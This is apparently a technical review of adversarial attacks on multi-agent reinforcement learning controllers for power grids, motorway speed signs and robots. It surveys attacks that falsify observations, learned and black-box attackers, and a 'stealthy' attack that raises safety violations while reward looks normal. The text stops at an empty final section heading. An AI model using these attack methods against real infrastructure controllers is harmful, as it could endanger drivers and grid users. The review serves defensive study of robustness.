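# Multi-agent reinforcement learning under adversarial attack in cyber-physical systems

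## Learning agents in physical systems and where an attacker can reach them

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers control through sensors and actuators. Examples include power grids, water plants, warehouses full of mobile robots and motorways with electronic speed signs. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is one way to build controllers for such a system. Several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do.

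*Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) reports that security research on these systems traditionally concentrated on keeping intruders out with cryptography and access control. Learned controllers add another problem, because a slight change to a neural network's input can produce a very different output. An intruder may therefore only need to feed the controller slightly wrong numbers, rather than take it over. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on learning agents, defines an adversarial attack as the intentional manipulation of an environment so that a target performs worse and acts against its own interest.

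### One control loop

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Roadside radar units, roughly one every 0.3 miles, measure traffic speed and density, and a network carries the readings to a traffic management centre. Every 30 seconds, software there chooses a speed limit for each of 67 overhead gantries, a second program checks the limits against the operator's rules, and the signs change. Drivers may or may not slow down, and the radar measures the resulting traffic.

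The whole loop consists of the sensor, network, controller, actuator and plant, which is the control engineer's word for the thing under control, here the traffic. Olowononi and colleagues locate the security problem in the path from sensor to actuator, because an attacker can change information at any link that carries it.

The corridor has 67 controllers instead of one because each gantry can show five different limits, so a single controller would have to choose among $5^{67}$, or about $7 \times 10^{46}$, complete settings. For power distribution, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) splits the job among agents because the devices that can hold voltage steady, such as the electronics behind rooftop solar panels, are numerous and scattered over wide areas. Factory work is already divided into subtasks that feed each other.

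Dividing control among several agents doesn't always improve performance. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) simulated a recycling line in which one agent sorted material and another pressed it into bales, and compared the pair with a single agent that did both jobs. The pair did better initially, but the single agent did slightly better once the researchers blocked invalid actions during training. A simple hand-written rule beat every learned controller in both conditions.

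Separate controllers still share the same physical system. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes a network in which six controllers adjust electrical demand. Each one acts locally, but the power-flow equations link all the voltages, and the voltage at every connection point (bus) must stay between 0.94 and 1.06 times its nominal value. A mistake by one controller therefore disturbs its neighbours' voltages, whether or not the controllers communicate.

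### How several agents learn together

At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a numerical score of how well things went. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. On Interstate 24 the observation has five entries: the speed and occupancy at the gantry's own sensor, the same two readings for the next gantry upstream, and the limit just set at the next gantry downstream. The action is a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms, which penalise high limits in congestion, favour a smooth step-down towards a queue, and favour high limits when the road is clear.

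Rewards often arrive late. Slowing traffic now, for example, may prevent a crash ten minutes later. Many algorithms therefore also train a critic, which estimates future reward, and use it to judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. The policy then shifts towards actions that did better than expected.

Learning gets harder with several agents because each one learns while the others are changing. A policy that worked against a neighbour's earlier behaviour may fail once that behaviour changes. Maus and colleagues count a system as MARL if the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, even when the agents never communicate and only alter a shared environment.

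The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which runs on one computer, a critic can use every agent's observations and actions. After training, the critic is switched off and each agent acts only on its own observation. An attacker who arrives after training can therefore corrupt only the policies and their inputs.

Two formal models recur in this field. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), agents see only parts of the true state $s_t$, act at the same time, and share one reward $R$. They seek policies that maximise

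$$J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right],$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a Markov game each agent has a reward of its own, $r_t^i$, and maximises

$$J^i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t^i\right].$$

The second form covers both competing and cooperating agents. Zhang and colleagues used it for their speed signs, which cooperate in practice because the safety term in each agent's reward favours coordination with its neighbours.

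Standen and colleagues point out that a Dec-POMDP has no place for an attacker, since all its agents share the same goal. This is true of an attacker who pursues a goal and adapts, for example by choosing the sensor errors that would do the most harm. But a Dec-POMDP can include a fixed disturbance, such as a sensor that always reads 5% high, in the rule that generates observations.

Four algorithms will come up repeatedly:

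- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent its own policy and its own critic, and the critic takes in everyone's observations and actions during training.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) limits how far a policy can move in one update and usually trains with a critic that uses information from the whole team.
- HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) updates the agents one after another, each update accounting for those already made, so that the agents need not be alike.
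- QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises, so each agent can simply pick its own best action.

Zhang and colleagues chose MAPPO because it trains stably and has few settings to tune. They also gave all 67 agents the same policy parameters, which was sensible because a policy that eight agents learned on a simulated seven-mile road could then run on the full corridor. But sharing a policy weakens security, because an input that misleads one copy will mislead every other copy that receives it.

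### Where an attacker can enter

The first point of attack is an agent's observations. An observation attack changes what the agent perceives but not its policy. Power engineers call this false data injection when the attacker replaces or shifts measurements. Most of the observation attacks that Standen and colleagues collected altered images, typically from video games. They found one against the energy management of an electric vehicle, where the input is a short list of numbers. The inputs in grids and motorways are much more like the vehicle's, so the large literature on fooling image-based agents applies to them only by analogy.

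An attacker can also alter the action after the policy chooses it and before the actuator carries it out. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, identified attacks on actuators, and defences against them, as a gap in the research. A false observation can produce the same wrong command and may be easier to arrange.

An attacker can change a genuine message between agents in transit or send a new one. Standen and colleagues expect the changed message to be harder to defend against, because it still appears to come from a trusted sender. They add that agents that learn to communicate often invent codes that people can't read, so the attacker may have no reason to keep the change small. Their survey found only two papers on each kind of message attack, and the gap remains in some areas. *GridAnchor* (2026), which concerns agents that run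 energy systems, criticizes earlier work for training agents to act well without verifying what they tell each other in operation.

These categories overlap in real designs. On Interstate 24, the speed limit that one gantry chooses is both its action and a message to the next gantry upstream, where it makes up one fifth of the observation. In any chain built this way, an error at one agent can spread to agents whose own sensors work correctly.

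An attacker can also compromise an agent, which means controlling some or all of its observations, messages or actions. The worst case is a Byzantine agent, which may do or send anything, including different things to different neighbours. Owoputi and Ray (2022), in *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems*, draw a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents as points and communication links as lines. They cite a mathematical analysis by Mustafa and Modares in which an attack on one agent harms intact agents that are reachable from it. In competitive settings, the attacker may be an opponent who takes only legal actions and steers the game into situations that the victim never learned to handle. Standen and colleagues rate this as the most feasible of their attack types, because it requires no break-in, but also as the most difficult and least effective.

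Finally, an attacker can corrupt the training. Huang and colleagues describe how false rewards, false observations or altered commands during learning can teach an agent a harmful policy with little effort by the attacker. If training happens in a simulator, the attacker needs access to the simulator or its data. If the agents keep learning in service, their sensor readings become training data, so an attack on observations also becomes an attack on training, with no extra effort. The survey by Standen and colleagues covers only attacks during operation. It draws on 57 papers from a search that ended around 2021. A version of it appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

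### Describing the attacker

A claim that a controller "withstands attack" is meaningful only if it specifies the attack. Huang and colleagues ask for an attack model to include the attacker's goals, the attacks available, and what the attacker knows.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the policy, including its weights, and can calculate which change to the input does the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and often builds a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes the same attack works on the real policy. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training algorithm and the layout of the grid but not the weights. Standen and colleagues add attackers with no information, who might rotate a camera or inject noise.

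The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make to each observation or action. For an observation $o_t^i$ and its falsified version $\tilde{o}_t^i$, researchers commonly write

$$\lVert \tilde{o}_t^i - o_t^i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which says that no single entry may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The number means little without its units. *PowerZooJax* rescales voltage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1, so the safe band runs from −0.6 to 0.6 on the agent's scale, and a budget of 0.1 allows a false shift of 1% of nominal voltage. With a different rescaling the same 0.1 could be trivial or enormous. Comparing budgets across papers is risky for this reason alone.

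The number of agents an attacker reaches matters just as much. Owoputi and Ray distinguish attacks on one agent from attacks on the entire fleet. They also classify attacks by timing, as continuous, at intervals, or triggered by an event such as the arrival of a certain agent. An attacker who picks the moment well can do the same damage with far fewer false readings.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack tries only to disturb behaviour, while others try to induce a specific action, steer the system into a specific state, or minimise the victim's reward. In a physical plant, attacks that target a specific action or state are the worrying ones, and average reward can hide them. A stealthy attack keeps the signals watched by a stated detector within their normal range, so stealth is always relative to that detector. An adaptive attacker designs or trains the attack against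 the defence actually in place.

### What the physical side changes

Much of the research on adversarial attacks has used video games and simple simulations. Power grids and motorways differ from these in ways that help the attacker in some respects and the defender in others.

Because physical processes have inertia, a traffic jam persists after the false reading that caused it has gone, whereas an agent in a game that misreads one frame usually recovers with the next. Inertia also protects the system. On Interstate 24, the controllers act every 30 seconds on readings averaged over 90 seconds. If traffic is steady, a single bad 30-second reading makes up only about a third of the average, though it affects three decisions. This is one reason to treat robustness, the performance that a system keeps during an attack, separately from resilience, how well it recovers.

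Physical systems have hard limits, but reward is an average, so a policy with an excellent average can still push one bus outside its voltage band. In the *PowerZooJax* task, cutting energy losses tends to move voltages towards the edge of that band. A well-tuned controller therefore leaves less margin, and an attacker can push a voltage outside the band with a smaller falsification of the controller's data.

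Engineers usually put fixed rules between a learned policy and the actuator, which prevents some of what an attacker could otherwise do. One rule on Interstate 24 blocks any speed limit that exceeds the next one downstream by more than 10 miles per hour. It uses only the chosen limits, so it works regardless of the sensor readings. Another rule keeps posted limits close to measured traffic speed. It helps when the policy behaves oddly, but it uses the same sensor feed as the policy, so any error in the feed affects the rule too.

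The time an agent has to choose each action varies widely between systems. The learned racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) act 50 times a second, the speed signs twice a minute, and the *PowerZooJax* voltage controllers once every half hour. A five-second check is practical for the voltage controllers but too slow for a drone.

Networks in physical systems are sparse, whereas Standen and colleagues call broadcast, in which every agent's message reaches all the others, the most common arrangement in MARL research. A speed-sign agent, for example, gets information only from its immediate surroundings. Sparse links slow the spread of false information, but they also leave an agent with few independent sources to check it against.

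Ordinary faults can look the same as attacks. A sensor stuck at 65 miles per hour because of a loose connector reports the same number as one that an attacker holds there. Packets also go missing on ordinary days, and the Interstate 24 software routinely fills gaps in its sensor data. Huang and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly studied falsified values and seldom jamming. This is a problem because jamming is the attack that most resembles an ordinary communication failure.

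### How much of this runs outside simulation

Little reinforcement learning has been deployed in physical systems, and even less of it is publicly documented. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most reinforcement learning for networked devices has never been used outside simulation, and cites two surveys, covering areas such as power grids, traffic and factories, that also call deployment a major challenge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that outside games, language models and robotics, field applications are rare and seldom adequately documented.

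The system on Interstate 24 is the strong exception. It went live on 8 March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same project, measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data and reported that the policy coped with it. At gantries without special speed caps, the learned policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time. Across all 67 gantries, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, mostly because the fixed rules must enforce those caps.

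Zhang and colleagues report that the system responds to unexpected congestion 75% faster than the rule-based software it replaced. They also report 26% fewer crashes per unit of traffic, based on preliminary data. The crash comparison is with earlier periods that had no variable limits, so it can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of the signs. Neither figure measures how the system behaves under attack.

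Yokogawa (2025), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company claims the agents cut the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) by 10 to 15%, and power use by about 5%. These figures come from a company press release, issued while the detailed evaluation was still under way. The agents work inside the plant's existing control system and rely on its safety functions.

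Experiments with physical robots have been small or run in controlled conditions. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) tested robots that divided the work of serving several machines, but with their arms disabled. In *PRIMAL3* (2026), eight physical robots navigated a grid alongside 92 virtual ones. The racing drones flew in a hall with 42 motion-capture cameras, and one desktop computer ran every agent's policy, so the setup had little of the network that an attacker might exploit in the field.

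Less deployment is documented for electricity. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) attributes the difficulty of practical deployment to safety constraints, the amount of training data needed, and rare but critical emergencies. City traffic lights are in a similar position. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11 to 32% less average delay at one simulated intersection, but lists several obstacles to using such control on real streets.

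Good results in simulation can also disappear on a physical system, even without an attacker. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a single learned controller with a rule-based one. The learned controller did better over 90 simulated days, at 7.2 against 8.8 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, but worse on the physical system, at 8.6 against 8.3. The physical trial lasted three days, which is too short to settle which controller is better but long enough to show that the simulated advantage did not carry over. Research on attacks also relies on simulation. For instance, the traffic and voltage tasks in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are simulations built from real-world data, so any damage measured in them still has to be confirmed on physical systems.

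## How false sensor readings turn into harmful joint actions

A false reading does harm only through the actions that follow from it. In an example with invented numbers, the policy for one gantry on Interstate 24 scores a limit of 50 miles per hour at 2.1 and a limit of 60 at 2.0, so the sign should show 50. An attacker who raises the measured speed by two miles per hour may push the score for 60 above the score for 50, and the sign then shows 60. The operator's step rule allows this if the next sign downstream shows 50. Drivers reach the queue faster and the queue grows, so a few minutes later even the intact sensors measure worse traffic. The next gantry upstream also receives the 60 as one of its five inputs.

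In symbols, the attacker adds $\delta_t^i$ to the observation of agent $i$, the policy returns a different action, and the plant moves to a different state:

$$\tilde{o}_t^i=o_t^i+\delta_t^i,\qquad \tilde{a}_t^i=\pi^i(\tilde{o}_t^i),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde{a}_t^i,a_t^{-i}),$$

where $a_t^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits only the first of these changes. A policy that picks from a short list ignores most small perturbations, but one that tips the ranking of two actions changes the command completely. A policy with a continuous output, such as a voltage setting, responds more gradually. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the output can move per unit of input, so the change in the command is at most $L\varepsilon$.

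### Random noise, gradient steps and learned attackers

The weakest attack adds random noise within the budget and uses no knowledge of the policy. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) measured the effect of noise of up to 0.1 per entry on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which every unit is an agent and the team shares a reward. A QMIX team of three Stalkers and five Zealots (two kinds of soldier) won 94% of its battles with noise on one or two agents, compared with 90% without noise. Zhou and Liu conclude that some noise helps the agents, but they ran only 32 battles per setting, so the difference is about one battle.

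A stronger attack uses the policy's gradient, which gives the effect of each input entry on the output. The fast gradient sign method moves every entry by the full budget in the damaging direction:

$$\tilde{o}_t^i=o_t^i+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{o}\,\ell(o_t^i)\right),$$

where the loss $\ell$ grows as the policy turns away from its normal action. This cut the same team's wins to 65% with one victim and 13% with two. But the attack is greedy. It makes an agent act wrongly now, whether or not the mistake matters to the team, and a soldier who steps the wrong way with no enemy in sight loses nothing.

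*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) explains why an attacker can't simply calculate which wrong action would harm the team most. QMIX learns its team value assuming that every agent picks its best action, so the value becomes unreliable when one agent doesn't. The calculation also includes a maximum, which blocks the gradient. Finally, a wrong action may not harm the team until much later.

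So the attacker has to learn by trial and error which mistakes lead to defeat, which makes the attack a reinforcement learning problem of its own. After training, the other agents' policies are fixed, and from the victim's position they are part of the environment, like the terrain. The attacker can then look for a policy $\mu$ for the victim's action $a_t^v$ that solves

$$\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t^v,a_t^{-v})\right],\qquad a_t^v\sim\mu(\cdot\mid o_t^v).$$

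The attacker's objective is the team's objective with the sign reversed and all policies but one held fixed. Because this objective sums future rewards, the attacker can choose an action that does no harm now if it leads to a larger loss for the team later.

Lin and colleagues trained such a policy to choose target actions for one Stalker in a QMIX team of five. They then searched for a small change to the Stalker's observation that would make its own policy take the target action. Replays show the effect of planning. When the target was always the action that the Stalker's own policy valued least, the Stalker walked off, hid, and survived its team's defeat. The learned attacker also made the Stalker hide, but then sent it back to die once the team was nearly beaten, and occasionally lured teammates away.

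| Source of the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, no attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Action that its policy values least | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned attacker | 9.39 | 0% |

These figures come from direct control of the Stalker, with 500 battles per method. Most of the damage comes from losing one useful soldier out of five, since random actions already made the team lose nearly every battle. Planning lowered the reward further, but only from 11.1 to 9.4. False observations lowered the reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control (10.65), and the team never won. The changes to the observations added up to 8.3 on average across 96 entries that each run from −1 to 1. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also falsified the observations of one Stalker in a QMIX team of five, and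 its newer attack lowered the team's reward by more than any earlier attack in the same comparison.

A planned attack does little harm if the attacker can't make the victim take the planned actions. When Lin and colleagues built up the false observation in fixed steps of 0.1, the team won 83% of its battles against the planning attacker, but only 2% against the one that always chose the least-valued action. Increasing the step size after each failed attempt reduced wins to zero. The researchers also penalized target actions that the victim's policy rated far below its first choice, so that the attacker would save hard-to-induce actions for the moments when they did the most damage. The average change needed fell from 9.0 to 8.3.

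A learned attack can still be weak. Zhou and Liu also tested an attacker that learned to produce false observations directly, without first choosing a target action. When it attacked two agents, the team of three Stalkers and five Zealots still won 81% of its battles. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the number of possible joint observations, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Choosing the victim and the moment

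Lin and colleagues fixed the victim in advance, but an attacker who can reach several sensors can choose among victims, and the best one may change from one moment to the next. Zhou and Liu search over combinations of victims and target actions at every step. They start with 400 random candidates, recombine them, and keep those with the lowest predicted team value. They predict this value with a separate value function, trained on battles that included random moves so that it could estimate the value of teams with a misbehaving member. One gradient step then produces the false observation.

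On the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, this attack, which chooses its victims, cut the QMIX team's win rate to 32% with one victim and to zero with two. A two-stage learned attacker that switched victims at random left the team with 65% and 10%. On a map with eight identical marines and one victim, however, the team won 77% of battles against the random attacker and 84% against the one that chose its victim. Choosing the victim seems to help the attacker when agents have different jobs, although the gap on the marine map is only about two battles.

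This method still needs the weights of the victims' policies. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with a method called AdapAM. It records what each agent observes and does, trains a copy of each policy by imitation, and uses the copies to calculate the false observations. A learned selector picks the victim first and then the target action, which keeps the number of options manageable. The method is black-box only with respect to the policies, because the selector receives the full state of the environment, which an attacker on a real road network would rarely have.

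Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM on four battle maps, two football drills and two navigation tasks. It cut the win rate of a team of eight marines from 100% to zero, while Lin and colleagues' attack on a fixed victim cut it only to 32%. Attacking one victim has less effect on a large team, and a team of 27 marines still won 28% of its battles under AdapAM, compared with 23% when every agent received random perturbations. Chen and colleagues claim that AdapAM had the strongest results in all cases against teams trained to resist attack, but their figures show that random perturbations of every agent did more damage to those teams on the two largest maps.

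Their comparison also shows that random noise is weak when it is small and reaches few agents, but not in general. The largest entry in the all-agent perturbations reached 0.31 to 0.40, at least three times Zhou and Liu's limit, and the eight marines won only 6% of their battles. Chen and colleagues took this method from *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose state perturbations had cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO teams from 100% to below 15%.

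Some attackers need even less information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an attacker using only observations did nearly as much damage on two StarCraft tasks as one with full access to the policy. The paper's main method relies on correlations between the agents' observations and works less well when those correlations are weak. Neighbouring traffic sensors or voltages are usually well correlated, so the method may work well on physical plants, but the experiments were all in games and grid worlds.

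Traffic research has mostly assumed stronger attackers. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) finds that earlier attacks on learned traffic lights needed the policy's gradients, the reward channel, the complete traffic state or many coordinated vehicles. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies the last kind, with groups of vehicles sending false data to shorten their own trips. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined, presumably because they competed for the same green light. But when attackers want to cause damage, compromising more agents usually does more harm.

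### How teammates carry the error

Once the victim acts, its teammates receive accurate data about a situation the attacker caused. In the StarCraft battles, each agent observes the distance, position and health of teammates in view, so when the attacker makes a Stalker retreat, the others' observations accurately reflect the retreat. A check on their sensors would find no fault. Similarly, one controller's wrong command on a power line shifts voltages that its neighbours measure correctly.

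Teammates may make matters worse by following the victim, or limit the damage by covering for it. Existing attacks exploit both responses. Adversarial Minority Influence takes control of one agent to mislead the others, while Wolfpack attacks one agent and then those that come to help it. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead include the helpful response in the attacker's calculation. They study teams that must respect explicit safety limits, so their work is the closest of these attack studies to a plant operator's concerns.

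### An attack on safety limits

Zhu and colleagues use a constrained Markov game. The agents share a reward $R$, and each agent $i$ also has a safety cost $C^i$ with a ceiling $c^i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]\le c^i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action. The reward measures how well the team does its task, and the cost measures how often or how badly it breaks a safety limit. The attacker tries to maximise the total cost over all agents while keeping each perturbation within $\varepsilon$ and the average reward at or above its normal level. The attacker knows the policies, the critics and the full state, but can't choose the $m$ compromised agents, which Zhu and colleagues draw at random.

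When several agents are compromised, their errors can combine in ways that no single error reveals. Suppose two cars normally reach a crossing three seconds apart, and a gap below one second counts as unsafe. If the first car slows by 1.2 seconds, the gap is 1.8 seconds. If only the second car speeds up by 1.2 seconds, the gap is again 1.8 seconds. Both changes together leave 0.6 seconds. Zhu and colleagues call this non-separable safety coupling and define it as

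$$\Delta_{\text{NSSC}}=\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\Delta_i,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of compromised agents, $\Delta_i$ is the rise in predicted cost when only agent $i$ changes its action, and $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the rise when they all do. In the example both single terms are zero and the joint term is positive. An attacker who optimises each car separately would see no reason to touch either one, so the method chooses all target actions together. The coupling can also be negative, for example when two errors cancel out.

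The benign agents may counteract the attack, an effect Zhu and colleagues call cooperative resistance. They prove that if the team is exactly at its safety limit and the benign agents' actions affect the cost at all, some small change in those actions would offset a small harmful deviation. They don't prove that a trained policy will make that change.

The attack, called MinMax, assumes the strongest correction within a limited range. Writing $\mathcal{U}$ for the benign agents, $\nu^j$ for the correction by benign agent $j$, and $Q$ for a critic's estimate, it selects

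$$\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}^{\star}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}}\;\min_{\nu}\;Q\!\left(s,\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}},\{a^j+\nu^j\}_{j\in\mathcal{U}}\right),\qquad \lVert\nu^j\rVert_2\le\alpha\sigma^j,$$

where $\sigma^j$ is the usual spread of agent $j$'s actions and $\alpha$ sets how much correction to expect. The calculation alternates between the two sides. It finds the correction that lowers $Q$ most, adjusts the compromised agents' targets to raise $Q$ again, and repeats. A second stage then looks for perturbations within $\varepsilon$ that bring each victim's output close to its target.

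All agents act at the same moment, so benign agents can respond to an attack only after the next observation. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the predicted corrections with how the benign agents' actions changed one step later. The predictions fitted better when the calculation included resistance, particularly when the safety cost was high.

MinMax has two variants, MinMax-C, which uses the critic that predicts safety cost, and MinMax-R, which uses the critic that predicts reward. MinMax-R often worked just as well as MinMax-C, even though the attack targets safety.

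### Results by environment and algorithm

Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four learning algorithms. MAPPO-Lag adds a penalty for safety cost to MAPPO and increases the penalty's weight while the team exceeds its cost limit. HASAC-Lag does the same with a different learning method, HASAC. WCMASAC penalises the worst part of the range of possible costs instead of the average, and MACPO looks for a policy update that stays within the limit at every learning step.

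The most detailed results come from a task in which six agents control two simulated robotic hands that turn objects. The safety cost is 1 for every step in which a certain finger moves beyond its permitted range. With three agents compromised and $\varepsilon=0.06$, the average reward and cost per episode were:

| Algorithm | No attack (reward / cost) | Random noise | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
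| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 497.4 / 128.8 | 537.6 / 129.8 | 567.2 / 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 / 0.0 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 626.6 / 21.4 | 653.1 / 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 634.9 / 26.3 | 660.5 / 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 501.9 / 46.9 | 552.4 / 46.8 | 586.4 / 50.1 |

On MAPPO-Lag and WCMASAC, random noise barely changed the safety cost, and only a directed attack did real harm. On MACPO and HASAC-Lag, noise raised the cost about as much as MinMax-C did, but it also lowered the reward, which MinMax-C did not. For those two algorithms, the main benefit of MinMax-C's elaborate calculation was that it made the attack harder to notice.

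The improvement over earlier directed attacks is fairly small. A simpler attack that also follows the cost critic but ignores resistance reached a cost of 18.6 on MAPPO-Lag, compared with 21.4 for MinMax-C. Zhu and colleagues compared each MinMax variant with its simpler counterpart in 12 settings, and all 24 one-sided tests favoured MinMax at the 5% level. But in seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

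In the second environment, six agents move the parts of a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, along a corridor with moving obstacles. At $\varepsilon=0.08$, the cost rose with the number of compromised agents for all four algorithms, and MinMax-R did the most damage to each. Noise often greatly reduced the reward once several agents were compromised, which would make the attack easy to notice.

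The third environment is an intersection without traffic lights, where six vehicles incur a cost when they come too close to colliding. Zhu and colleagues tested only WCMASAC, with one compromised vehicle and $\varepsilon=0.04$. Choosing a target action before choosing the perturbation raised the average cost. With only one victim, the attack cannot exploit coupling among victims, so the increase must come from the two-stage selection and the allowance for resistance. The attack was strongest when set to allow for a moderate correction, with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.06.

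An attack also has to run fast enough for the system it targets. With two victims in the hand task, MinMax took about 0.6 seconds per step, which is fast enough to attack the speed signs on Interstate 24 but far too slow to attack racing drones.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can create a weakness by making agents more predictable. Their experiments can't settle this because all four algorithms train under safety constraints, with no unconstrained team for comparison.

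### Why the upper bound does not predict damage

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much one step of the attack can raise the expected safety cost:

$$\tilde{V}_c(s)-V_c(s)\le 2m^2\varepsilon L_{\max}c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$V_c(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde{V}_c(s)$ is the expected cost with one. $L_{\max}$ is the largest Lipschitz constant among the policies, which here is the most an agent's action probabilities can shift per unit of perturbation. $c_{\text{ind}}$ bounds a single agent's influence on the cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state.

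The limit contains $m^2$ because it is twice the product of two bounds that are each proportional to $m$. False observations at $m$ agents shift the probabilities of their joint actions by at most $mL_{\max}\varepsilon$, and changing the actions of $m$ agents changes the predicted cost by at most $m$ times the largest effect of changing one agent's action. A lasting attack adds a term in $m^3\varepsilon^2$ because the team drifts into states it would not normally visit. For an attack of $K$ steps, the limit grows roughly in proportion to $K$ while $K$ is small.

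An upper bound limits the damage, but the actual damage can be anywhere below it. In the hand task under MinMax-C, three compromised agents raised the cost above its normal level by 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as one did, depending on the algorithm. If the increase had grown with the square of $m$, it would have been nine times as large. The bound also barely depends on how dangerous the present situation is. For three of the four algorithms, $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the bracket lies between 99 and 100 whatever the value of $p_{\text{unsafe}}$.

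The measured damage, by contrast, understates the worst case. In several tests, a larger perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ led to a lower safety cost, and on WCMASAC with two or three victims the cost peaked near $\varepsilon = 0.06$. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could still use every smaller perturbation. The search therefore missed better attacks, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the measured cost and the bound.

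### Normal reward, failing safety

In the hand task, MinMax-R raised WCMASAC's reward from 632.9 to 660.5 and more than tripled its safety cost. This happens because safety training makes a policy give up some reward to stay within a limit, so actions with a higher reward often lie close to the limit or beyond it. An attacker who pushes the team towards more reward can therefore make it exceed the limit without aiming to. Zhu and colleagues show that the reward does not fall as long as the compromised agents gain at least as much as the benign agents lose by correcting for them.

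An operator who watches only average reward would conclude that the team is working slightly better than usual. Most of the StarCraft studies report only reward or win rate, so they can't detect this kind of failure.

Zhu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the average reward stays at or above normal, so the term means only that monitoring reward would not reveal the attack. An alarm on the finger's position, or on the gap between two cars, could catch the violations. The simulations compute the safety cost from the true state, which is always available, but an alarm in a real plant has to rely on sensors, which the attacker may also be able to falsify.

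## A worked case: voltage control in a microgrid fed false measurements

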